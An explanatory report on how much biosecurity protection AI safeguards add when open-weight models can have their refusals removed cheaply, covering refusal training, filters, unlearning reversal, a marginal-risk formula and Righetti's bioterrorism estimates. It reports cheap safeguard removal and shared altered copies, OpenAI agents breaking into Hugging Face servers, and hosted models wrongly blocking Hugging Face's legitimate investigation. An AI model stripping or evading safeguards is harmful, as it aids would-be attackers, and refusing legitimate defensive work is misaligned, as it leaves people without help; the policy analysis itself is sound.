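# How much biosecurity do AI model safeguards add when they can be removed or bypassed through other sources?

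## Safeguards, open weights and the people they are meant to stop

Large AI models learn from enormous collections of text that include a good deal of biology. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures intended to stop a model from helping with harmful work, including making biological weapons. How much protection a safeguard gives depends partly on how hard it is to undo and partly on what other help an attacker could find. A model's refusal does little to stop someone who can easily remove the safeguard or get the same answer from another model or a textbook, but it does more to stop someone who can do neither.

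### Hosted and open-weight models

An AI model is, at its core, a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values, which determine the model's output for any input. How well safeguards work depends heavily on who holds the weights.

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. People who use ChatGPT or Claude send requests over the internet and never have access to the weights. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 or Moonshot's Kimi models, publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model and alter it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that "open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source", because many developers who publish weights keep the training data and much of the code to themselves. The missing data and code matter much less to someone who only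 wants to change how the model behaves than to someone who wants to rebuild it from scratch.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to the full release of weights, data and code. At one of the middle levels, customers can train a hosted model further while it stays on the provider's machines. Keeping a model hosted also depends on security, because anyone who stole a copy of the weights would have much the same thing as an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025.

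According to Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can intervene after release by monitoring and limiting use, spotting unusual activity, investigating abuse, cutting off accounts, updating the safeguards and retiring the model. The host can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. Websites that distribute models can delete a listing, which puts off casual users, but nobody can delete the copies that people already have.

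The same freedom has benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone, and university researchers can study a model they could never afford to train. CBS News describes a recent example in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that distributes models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with hosted models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

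### The safeguards, and what a download does to them

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of data. It shifts the model's behaviour towards the new examples while leaving most of what the model has learned in place. People use it to adapt a model to legal drafting, medical notes or a language with few speakers, and it takes far less money and computing power than training a model from the beginning. A developer can fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a person who holds the weights can reverse this with more fine-tuning, in some published cases for a few hundred dollars. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through changes that looked harmless.

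Refusal training is the best-known safeguard. After the main training run, the developer uses examples and human ratings to teach the model to decline harmful requests. The knowledge stays in the weights. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people in biosecurity policy, calls this training "behavioral, not epistemic". A published model keeps its refusal training, so it will still refuse harmful requests from an ordinary user who downloads it. But anyone willing to retrain the model can remove the refusals, and a person without the skill to do that can often find a copy already altered.

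Input and output filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that read each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. They run on the host's computers, so a person who runs a private copy of the weights has no filters to bypass.

Account monitoring tracks what a user does over time, because a series of requests can be worrying even when each one looks innocent. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News, the company banned and reported the accounts and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could not have monitored these people if they had run a downloaded model on their own machines.

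Under managed access, the provider gives the most capable or least restricted version of a model only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Toh and Jain propose a scheme with open models for learning, registration for research and development, and recorded access for vetted organisations at the frontier. Restrictions on who may use a model are difficult to enforce or verify once its weights are published, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, citing Meta's release of its first LLaMA model in March 2023.

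Pretraining data filtering comes much earlier than the other safeguards. The developer leaves dangerous material out of the data from which the model first learns, so the model never acquires the knowledge. Of the five safeguards, this one best survives publication of the model's weights, because there is no hidden ability for an attacker to uncover. But sorting so much text is expensive and error-prone, and some of what a filter removes is useful to medicine. A user can also give the model the missing material, for example by connecting it to a search tool. And because the developer has to filter the data before training starts, filtering does nothing for models that have already been released.

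Developers who release a model's weights lose their filters and monitoring, but Kapoor and colleagues suggest that they could arrange some monitoring with the commercial hosting services through which many people use open-weight models. This would cover only people who choose to use such a host, and someone planning an attack has an obvious reason to avoid one.

### Text models and biological AI models

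Nearly all of these safeguards were designed for models that learn mainly from text. Biological AI models learn from DNA, RNA or protein data, and researchers use them to predict how biological molecules will behave or to design new ones. The risks differ because a biological model can produce a new design, while a text model mostly collects, explains and tailors what people have already written. Many of those designs fail in laboratory tests, and until recently operating the models took some expertise.

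Safeguards on biological AI models are rare. Bengio and colleagues cite one survey in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguard. In another study, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and well over half of those were fully open source. Much of this field therefore does not yet have safeguards that anyone would need to remove.

People are also starting to use the two kinds of model together. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer (*How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*) that he expects people to ask AI agents their biology questions, and the agents to use specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. If he is right, whether untrained people can use a biological model will increasingly depend on a text model's safeguards. How much this would add to the risk is unclear, and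 Bengio and colleagues found little research on it.

### Attackers and the stages of an attack

A biological attack can be divided into five stages: forming the intent, gathering information, obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work and releasing the agent. A failure at any stage can end the attempt. AI models are most relevant to gathering information and less so to laboratory work, where they can help a user understand what went wrong. Some experts think equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures remain serious obstacles for beginners, no matter what information they get from a model.

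A safeguard's value also depends on who is asking the model for help. A refusal is most likely to stop a novice, who has no training in biology and no laboratory and needs help at almost every stage. Transformer gives the example of the typical American mass shooter, a lone man in his thirties who intends to kill but has no particular expertise or resources.

The trained individual has a degree or a laboratory job, and practical skills that are hard to learn from reading. This person needs help only with particular gaps, can recognise a wrong answer, and can read the scientific literature directly. As many as 30,000 researchers have the laboratory skills to assemble one kind of virus, according to an estimate cited in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023).

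A funded group has several people, money and time. It can recruit a biologist and pay someone to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so an expense that would stop a novice may barely matter to it. A state has its own laboratories and specialists and may have its own AI models, so a safeguard on a commercial product is at most an inconvenience to it.

Safeguards on text models are therefore aimed mainly at the first two. Researchers disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled people faster or mainly enables people who could not have tried before. A refusal protects far more in the second case, because skilled people usually have other sources.

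### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

The argument over open weights and biological weapons took shape in the autumn of 2023. Seger and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, for example because they could help people develop biological or chemical weapons. They said in a footnote that they were not calling existing models too risky.

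Gopal and colleagues gave 17 volunteers two versions of Llama 2, at the time the largest model with public weights. One was Meta's own release, and the other was a version that outside developers had fine-tuned to stop refusing. The volunteers posed as openly malicious users. Meta's version almost always refused their requests, while the fine-tuned version almost always tried to answer. None of the volunteers reached a complete plan in the one to three hours available. Gopal and colleagues still concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons.

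Within weeks, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn replied with *Propaganda or Science* (2023), which followed up every citation on biological risk in the paper by Seger and colleagues. 1a3orn found that the best of them were statements by Anthropic based on data that nobody outside the company could see, and that the rest traced back to a single experiment without a control group. The study by Gopal and colleagues also had no control group working with a search engine alone, so nobody can tell how much its volunteers would have found without the model. One of the study's co-authors, commenting under *Propaganda or Science*, accepted that it did not show that the open models of the time made non-experts significantly more dangerous, but stood by its warning about later models.

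The experiment had no control group of people with only the internet, so it cannot show that an open model adds to what a malicious person could do. It did clearly show that someone with the weights can switch off a model's refusals, which only required comparing the two versions of the model.

Part of the problem was that some of the evidence was secret. An employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind much of this work, wrote in the same discussion that researchers are often persuaded partly by evidence they cannot publish, because a realistic account of the danger might help someone cause harm. Someone replied that an organisation asking for laws based on secret evidence has to be unusually careful in the reasoning it does show. Both points seem right to me, although they conflict.

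Kapoor and colleagues made the objection more general. They argued that researchers should measure marginal risk, meaning how much open models add to the danger beyond hosted models and older technology such as web search. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, and in most cases found too little research to tell whether the marginal risk was small or large.

The US government used the same test. An executive order of October 2023 asked for a report on open weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, responded in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report counts a risk as marginal only if open models pose more of it than hosted models, AI poses more of it than other technologies, and future releases add to what existing open weights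 already make possible.

NTIA wrote that no model of the time, open or hosted, gave more help with biological and similar weapons than the information already on the internet. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights but could not rule out restrictions for later models. In the meantime, it wanted the government to monitor the risk and track how quickly open models catch up with hosted ones. NTIA acknowledged that, under this plan, proof of danger might arrive only after a developer had released the dangerous model, when it would be too late to restrict it.

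### Since 2024

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on a new model because it might help people develop weapons, without waiting for proof that it would. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and a version of GPT-5 as highly capable in biology, and called this a "precautionary approach" in the absence of definitive evidence. Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude Opus 4 because its tests neither showed that the model crossed the company's threshold nor ruled it out. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk. NTIA's comparison with the internet has also become dated. Bengio and colleagues report that newer controlled studies and benchmarks suggest models help substantially more than the internet alone, though they want larger studies before relying on this.

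Open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats some leading hosted models on particular tasks. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter that acknowledged "real and distinct risks" in open weights but urged policymakers not to prohibit them. The signatories argued that open models help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a few days later that he thought the opposite was at least as likely.

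Companies do not yet share a standard for open release. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company may judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another publishes a comparable one after minimal testing.

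## How to work out what a safeguard adds

Companies can disagree about releasing similar models partly because "dangerous" can mean either what a model is able to help with or how much it adds to what people could do without it. Safeguards raise the same problem, because a test in which a model refuses nearly every harmful request does not show how many attacks those refusals prevent. A short formula separates the factors that determine that number, though most of its inputs are uncertain.

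### The formula

For one kind of attacker over one year:

harm prevented = N × s × (p − q) × h

N is the number of serious attempts at an attack. Someone who asks a model an alarming question out of curiosity does not count.

The share s is the proportion of those attackers who never get the blocked help from this model. With an open-weight model, s is the share who cannot or will not undo the safeguard, which takes money, skill and data. With a hosted model, it is the share who fail to get past the filters or whom the provider cuts off before they get that help.

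An attempt succeeds with probability p if the model helps fully, and with probability q if the attacker relies on the best fallback, which is the most useful source of help still available when the model refuses. The fallback might be another AI model, a textbook, a colleague, or the restricted model's answers to harmless-looking questions. The model's uplift over the fallback is p − q. If the fallback is better than the model, the uplift counts as zero, because a sensible attacker would use the fallback even if the model didn't refuse.

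Finally, h is the average harm from a successful attack, in deaths or money. The calculation gives the safeguard's marginal value, which is the expected harm it prevents, given everything else an attacker can use and all other defences.

Both p and q refer to the whole attack, so they already include the chance that the laboratory work fails, a supplier refuses an order or the police notice. A model's higher score on a biology test may be a sign that p has risen, but it does not measure p.

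An analyst can easily count the same weakness twice. If someone publishes an altered copy of the restricted model, s falls, whereas q rises if a different developer publishes an equally capable model. Counting either event in both s and q would make the safeguard look worse than it is.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same arithmetic to estimate the harm that AI adds. For each route of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, subtracts the same product for a world without AI, and then adds up the results. A single multiplier accounts for how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for a model that the public can use over the internet, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for open weights, so it combines the effects of copying, fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.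 Keeping s and q separate takes more work, but it shows whether a safeguard is failing because people can remove it or because they do not need to.

### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year, and each has a 1.0% chance of success with a certain model's help. With no restriction on the model, one attempt a year succeeds on average.

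The developer now adds a restriction that holds for half of the attackers. If their best fallback gives them a 0.8% chance of success, their 50 attempts produce 0.4 successes a year instead of 0.5, so the restriction prevents 0.1 successes a year, or one every ten years. If their best fallback gives them only a 0.2% chance, the same 50 attempts produce 0.1 successes a year, so the restriction prevents 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years. The same safeguard prevents four times as many successes in the second case because the attackers' alternatives are worse.

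If the fallback is still poor but the restriction holds for only 5% of attackers, perhaps because it has become easy to remove, the restriction prevents 0.04 successes a year, or one every 25 years.

Suppose, lastly, that a physical barrier, such as the difficulty of laboratory work, cuts every chance of success to a tenth.

| Restriction holds for | Chance with the model | Chance with the best fallback | Successes prevented a year | The same, with the physical barrier |
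|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.04 | 0.004 |

With the barrier in place, the safeguard prevents a tenth as many successful attacks, but the total risk is also a tenth as large. In the middle row, the safeguard therefore prevents 40% of successful attacks with or without the barrier. It is correct to say both that the safeguard removes 40% of the risk and that it stops one attack every 25 years. Anyone deciding whether the safeguard is worth its cost needs the second figure.

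A barrier might also reduce the two groups' chances of success by different amounts. If the model helped people overcome the barrier, the chance with the model might fall only to 0.5%, while the chance with the fallback fell to 0.02%. The restriction in the middle row would then prevent 0.24 successes a year instead of 0.04. A strong physical barrier therefore reduces a safeguard's value only to the extent that the model cannot help people past it.

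### How the value can fall to almost nothing

Because the terms multiply, a safeguard adds little if any one of them is close to zero. This happens if hardly anyone attempts an attack, if a successful attack would do little damage, or if nearly everyone who tries can remove or bypass the restriction.

The remaining possibility is that p and q are almost equal. This can happen if the model knows too little to be useful or another source is just as good. It can also happen if the attacker is too skilled to benefit from help, or if the physical barriers are too high for help to make a difference.

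What a developer should do depends on which of these is true. Tamper resistance is how hard it is for an attacker who holds the weights to remove a safeguard. In the invented example, better tamper resistance might raise the share of attackers for whom the restriction holds from 5% to 50%. This would prevent an extra 0.36 successes a year if the fallback gave them a 0.2% chance of success, and an extra 0.09 if it gave them a 0.8% chance. If another model gave them the same 1.0% chance, it would prevent none.

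That last case can mislead. Suppose two equally capable models each give an attacker a 1.0% chance of success, and the next-best source gives 0.2%. If only one developer restricts its model, the formula gives a value of zero, because attackers can use the other one. If both developers restrict their models, and both restrictions work against the same half of the attackers, together they prevent 0.4 successes a year. Each developer could correctly calculate that acting alone achieves nothing, but if neither acts, a preventable risk remains. Google DeepMind states in its safety framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote, that its measures reduce risk for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

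Safeguards on a single product can also overlap. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested AI biology assistants with a second safeguard on top of the model provider's own. Two of the set-ups appeared properly selective about what they would help with, judging by their final behaviour. When the study separated the two layers, it attributed the selectivity in both set-ups to the provider's layer. The added safeguard had changed the results by −4.3 points in one and 0.0 in the other. The study measured the assistants' behaviour and did not claim to show any reduction in biological risk.

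### Kapoor and colleagues' six steps

The formula says what to multiply but not how to find the numbers. Kapoor and colleagues borrowed a method from computer security, where analysts describe a threat and the existing defences before asking what a new tool changes. They proposed six steps for judging the misuse of open models:

1. Name the threat, including how someone would carry it out, who that person is and what resources they have.
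2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against whatever is new, by improving old defences or building others.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Most of these steps fit the formula. Naming the threat separates the kinds of attacker, and describing the existing risk and defences gives the chance of success with the fallback. The evidence in the fourth step concerns the difference between p and q. The fifth step adds time, which the formula leaves out. Defenders respond to new threats, sometimes with the help of the same models, so an estimate made on the day of release will go out of date.

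Kapoor and colleagues wrote the framework to judge the open release of a model, and judging a safeguard requires a slightly different comparison. The framework allows for this, because an analyst can compare an open release with either the world as it is or a more restricted release of the same model. They warn against assuming that the restricted release is safe, because if people can easily get past a hosted model's filters, publishing its weights adds less risk than it seems to.

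They applied the method to two kinds of misuse outside biology and reached different conclusions. They judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged the added risk to be considerable, because open models had made it much easier for non-experts to produce images of a particular person and there was no practical way to withdraw the models. Open-weight models cannot be recalled in either case, so that fact alone does not determine how much risk a release adds.

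Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to assess seven earlier studies and found six of them incomplete. The one on biological weapons, the Llama 2 experiment by Gopal and colleagues, described the threat and at least touched on existing defences, but omitted the other four steps. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed.

They note that the framework does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks, or count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. They add that it covers only the kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of.

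The general idea has since spread widely. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged as marginal risks. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI compared its own open-weight model with those already available. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

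### A model of bioterrorism with six inputs

Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), from the non-profit research organisation GovAI, is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on the problem. It examines what it would mean for the public if a test showed that an AI system helps people do dangerous laboratory work. It covers only attacks intended to start an epidemic, and only those by "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation.

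His model multiplies six numbers to get the expected deaths per year. He estimates most of them separately for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, science graduates (people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) and everyone else. The table gives his central estimates, with the groups in that order.

| Input | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
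| People with the relevant education and enough money | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | the same |
| Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% |
| Share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory | 67%; 26%; 26% | the same |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack grows into an epidemic with over 10,000 deaths | 20% | 20% |
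| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The right-hand column describes a hypothetical AI system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work by 10 percentage points. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges appointed by the US national security community rates as satisfactory. Righetti assumes the system has no further safeguards, to show what safeguards might be worth.

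He ran the calculation many thousands of times, drawing each input from a range, so multiplying the central estimates does not exactly reproduce his results. Without AI help, about 89,000 people could make a known virus and get past the other obstacles, and the yearly chance of a lone-wolf epidemic is 0.15%. With AI help, those numbers rise to 981,000 people and about 1%. The chance rises proportionally less than the number of people because most of the newly capable people belong to groups in which a smaller share want to attack. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to about 14,000 a year. If AI also helped to identify more dangerous viruses, expected deaths would be about 52,000 a year.

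The 12,000 extra deaths in the main scenario are roughly the most that safeguards could prevent there. A restriction would prevent them all only if it held against every attacker and no other source gave similar help. Suppose, again with invented fractions, that it held against half of the attackers and that help from other sources could produce half of the added risk. The restriction would then prevent about 3,000 deaths a year. If an equally capable unrestricted model were available, the restriction would prevent almost none.

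Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. With AI help, their median estimates were somewhat lower than Righetti's, at a 0.6% yearly chance and 8,000 deaths. They had already read his figures in a draft, which he acknowledges may have anchored them, so their estimates support his less than independent ones would. For several inputs, he also drew on a separate, larger survey whose participants had not seen his estimates, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025).

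Righetti thinks the evidence is weakest for two inputs, the number of people who would try an attack and the chance that a released virus would spread. Nobody has carried out an attack of this kind, so he estimated the number of people from other crimes, such as attempts to use different weapons or to assassinate US presidents. Public records probably miss many plots. Some specialists told him that the true number of people in the United States who intend to use one particular poison is more than 30 times what the records suggest. He relied heavily on private conversations to estimate the chance of spread, because the surveyed experts had split into two camps.

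His conclusion about who poses the greatest risk today depends on one of these weak inputs. He estimates that without AI help, biology PhDs account for most of the risk, with a 0.35% yearly chance of an attack by a PhD and a 0.1% chance of one by a science graduate. Far more graduates are capable of an attack, but PhDs rank higher largely because he assumes that each is ten times as likely to want to attack. Four of the eleven reviewers thought that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalised, and two argued the opposite. If PhDs and graduates were equally likely to want to attack, a rough multiplication of his central estimates would make graduates the greater risk even without AI.

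A smaller problem is that he gives inconsistent figures for the share of science graduates who would overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory. The share is 26% in four of his tables, 33% in another and 50% in the text. The largest of these gaps is about a factor of two, which is small compared with the width of his ranges for expected deaths. Those ranges are 146 to 35,000 a year without AI help and 1,200 to 305,000 with it, so they overlap.

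Anterola and colleagues tried similar arithmetic on biology a year later and decided that the evidence was too limited to support any number. They used the exercise to identify what evidence was missing. Righetti would probably reply that decisions have to be made anyway, and that people can at least use a rough model to see where they disagree. His results are more convincing as a guide to which inputs matter than as a forecast of deaths.

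### Small chances of very large harm

A safeguard that prevents very few attacks can still save many lives on average if each attack would be deadly enough. The safeguard in the last row of the invented example prevents 0.004 successful attacks a year. That averages one death prevented every 25 years if a successful attack would kill ten people, but 4,000 a year if it would kill a million. Righetti makes the same argument with a less extreme case, in which adding half a percentage point to the yearly chance of an outbreak that kills 300,000 people adds 1,500 expected deaths a year.

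The average death toll depends heavily on the worst outcomes. In most of the estimates Righetti compared, epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people kill between 1 and 4.5 million on average. When he leaves out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths, the averages fall to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. The experts he surveyed thought deliberate epidemics that large were far less likely than the historical record of natural ones implies. Someone who accepts their view should value every safeguard in this area considerably less.

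Multiplying by a million deaths can make almost any precaution look worthwhile, including one whose effect somebody made up. Righetti notes that it is hard to tell a one-in-a-thousand event from a one-in-ten-thousand event when neither has ever happened. If the estimated chance is wrong by a factor of ten, the expected number of deaths will be wrong by the same factor.

Experiments cannot easily settle the matter either. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to detect the difference between a 0.2% and a 1.0% chance of success, and about 35,000 to tell 0.8% from 1.0%. Uplift trials, which compare people working with and without a model, therefore measure easier tasks at which more people succeed. If a small trial finds no significant difference, there could still be one large enough to matter, but people who want a restriction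 have to give a reason to think that it exists.

Long chains of estimates can also give a result that is too low. Righetti warned his reviewers that people who multiply several probabilities tend to make this mistake because they forget that anyone who has passed a difficult early stage is probably unusually able, and so more likely to pass the next one.

The argument from large harms also applies to the harm a restriction causes. If a safeguard sometimes blocks people working on vaccines, it slightly raises the expected toll of natural epidemics, which can also kill millions. The formula counts only the harm a safeguard prevents, so a developer would have to subtract the harm it causes separately. Righetti thinks the risk in his scenarios "demands action, but not overreaction", and he favours targeted safeguards that don't restrict most scientific uses. Small risks can also add up over a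 series of releases.

### When AI changes how many people try

So far, N has stayed the same whether or not the model helps. That may be wrong, because someone who believes that an attack is impossible has little reason to start. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three effects of AI on computer crime: criminals succeed more often, launch more attacks, and can go after more valuable or better defended targets. The first two carry over easily to biology.

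Suppose that 100 people a year would try if they had only the fallback, with its 0.8% success rate, but 200 would try if the model were freely available. Two attempts a year would succeed with no restriction, and 0.8 would succeed if everyone had to use the fallback. A restriction that holds for half of the potential attackers would therefore prevent 0.6 successes a year, six times the figure in the first row of the table. Most of that reduction would come from discouraging people from trying. This deterrent effect would disappear if the fallback were as well known as the model and seemed as promising, because the same people would then try.

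Righetti found that the two effects strengthen each other. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only the science graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only the number who would try, to one per million. When he raised both, expected deaths passed 100,000. In his main scenario he doubled the number of science graduates who would try, but he based this on judgement rather than measurement. One reviewer considered doing the same but decided it was too speculative.

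### The attackers whom an average hides

The formula applies to one kind of attacker at a time, and averaging over different kinds can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose 80 of the 100 attempts come from novices and 20 from trained people. A novice has a 0.25% chance of succeeding with the model and practically none without it, and the restriction holds for half the novices. A trained person has a 4% chance with the model and a 2% chance without it, but can always remove the restriction. The restriction therefore prevents 0.1 successes a year, all of them by novices.

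Using only averages would overstate what the restriction adds. It holds for 40% of attackers, and their average chance of success is 1.0% with the model and 0.4% without it. Those averages give 0.24 prevented successes, more than twice the true figure, because they include people who benefit a great deal from the model but whom the restriction never stops.

The group of attackers that matters most can also change as AI improves. A rough calculation from Righetti's central estimates puts science graduates' share of successful attacks at about a fifth without AI help and about three-fifths with it. In that case, a safeguard could prevent much of the harm AI adds even if it failed against every trained biologist.

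Persistence matters as well as training. Righetti estimates that only 8% of the people who put a month into such a project would keep going for a year, but that without AI help, those who did would produce 63% of the science graduates' successes in the laboratory. They would also have the most time to find a way round a restriction. Righetti concludes that AI could not raise the graduates' success rate by much unless it helped those who would otherwise give up after three to six months. A restriction is more likely to stop these less patient attackers, if removing it takes real effort and they have no equally good model to use instead.

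## What it costs to undo safeguards in an open-weight model

Refusal training takes very little effort to remove from an open-weight model. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 fine-tuning the largest version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, and cut its refusal rate to about 1%.

Refusals do not seem to have become much harder to remove since Llama 2. A team at RAND, an American research organisation, tested several open-weight models and found them about as capable as frontier models. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, said in a 2026 interview that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost" and "within reach of many capable actors". She did not give a price, and the capable actors she described may know much more than the novices whom refusals are most likely to stop.

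The Financial Times came closer to testing what a novice could do. In May 2026 its journalists removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the investigation. Working with Alice, an AI safety group, they also found that altered models would respond to requests about biological weapons. The answers could still be wrong or useless, so these tests do not show how much the altered models would help an attacker.

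Some models rarely refuse risky biology requests even before anyone removes their safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared how 52 open-weight and hosted models respond to biology requests they should refuse from the general public. The highest and lowest refusal rates differed by more than 90 percentage points.

### Why the knowledge comes back

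Refusal training is cheap to undo because it leaves the model's knowledge in place.

Developers have tried to go further with "unlearning", training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. The knowledge usually returns quickly. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers have reversed unlearning by fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples.

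Developers of these defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that when other researchers attacked the defences, even the best held for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Each step is one small adjustment to the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

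Few developers publish what it would take to undo their own safeguards. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation practices the paper proposed, and most met none. *Open Technical Problems* identified only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported fine-tuning it maliciously before release to see what an attacker could do.

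### One person pays and the rest download

Only the first person to remove a safeguard has to spend the $200 or the ten minutes. That person can publish the altered model, and anyone who finds it can download it without paying for fine-tuning, having training data or knowing how the safeguard was removed.

The creator of one removal program told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. These are his own figures, and he has an obvious interest in reporting large ones. There are also far fewer users than downloads, because one person may download many models or the same model several times. But *Open Technical Problems* puts the number of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards in the thousands, so the practice is common.

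Altered copies can appear soon after a release. The same programmer said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its publication. Google told the newspaper that such removal was a known challenge for all open models, and that it tests its models thoroughly before release.

In the formula from the previous section, *s* is the share of attackers who never get the blocked help from the model. Once someone shares an altered copy, *s* depends on how many attackers fail to find or run it, and the original cost of removal hardly matters. Suppose a developer raises the cost of removing refusals to $10,000. If one enthusiast pays this and publishes the result, the next thousand users pay nothing for the removal. The higher cost protects the public only if it deters everyone who would have shared an altered copy.

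Many of the people who remove refusals probably have no interest in weapons, and may just want a model that will write violent fiction or discuss drugs frankly. But removing refusals for one purpose tends to remove them for others too, so a copy made for harmless reasons may also answer questions about biological weapons. An attacker can therefore benefit from the work of people who would not want to help them.

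Someone who downloads an altered model still needs a computer that can run it. This rules out home use of the largest models, although somebody else could run an altered model and sell access to it. A novice may also struggle to tell a good altered copy from a bad one.

### Damage to the altered model

Removing refusals can make a model worse at other things, because the change may also affect parts of the model unrelated to refusing. Aleksander Fafuła (2026) reported unintended effects on how altered models from several families make decisions.

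The largest models may be the hardest to alter without making them perform worse. Vadym Hadetskyi, Dario Pasquini and Artem Sorokin (2026) tested safeguard removal on Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Removal is possible at that scale, but the outcome is uncertain, and the altered model often performs worse. When Moonshot released the weights of the even larger Kimi K3 in July 2026, there was no public evidence of how well it would perform after its safeguards were removed.

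Removing safeguards can damage a model's other abilities, which gives a developer some protection, but probably not much. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers trained a version of gpt-oss to stop refusing. It refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests, such as a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI has far better training tools than a hobbyist, so its result shows only that a skilled team can avoid the damage. But only one skilled team needs to publish a good copy, and an attacker might accept a slightly damaged model if it was still better than the alternatives.

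### Willingness and ability

Removing a model's refusals only gives users access to abilities the model already has. Making it better at biology than it was on release costs much more.

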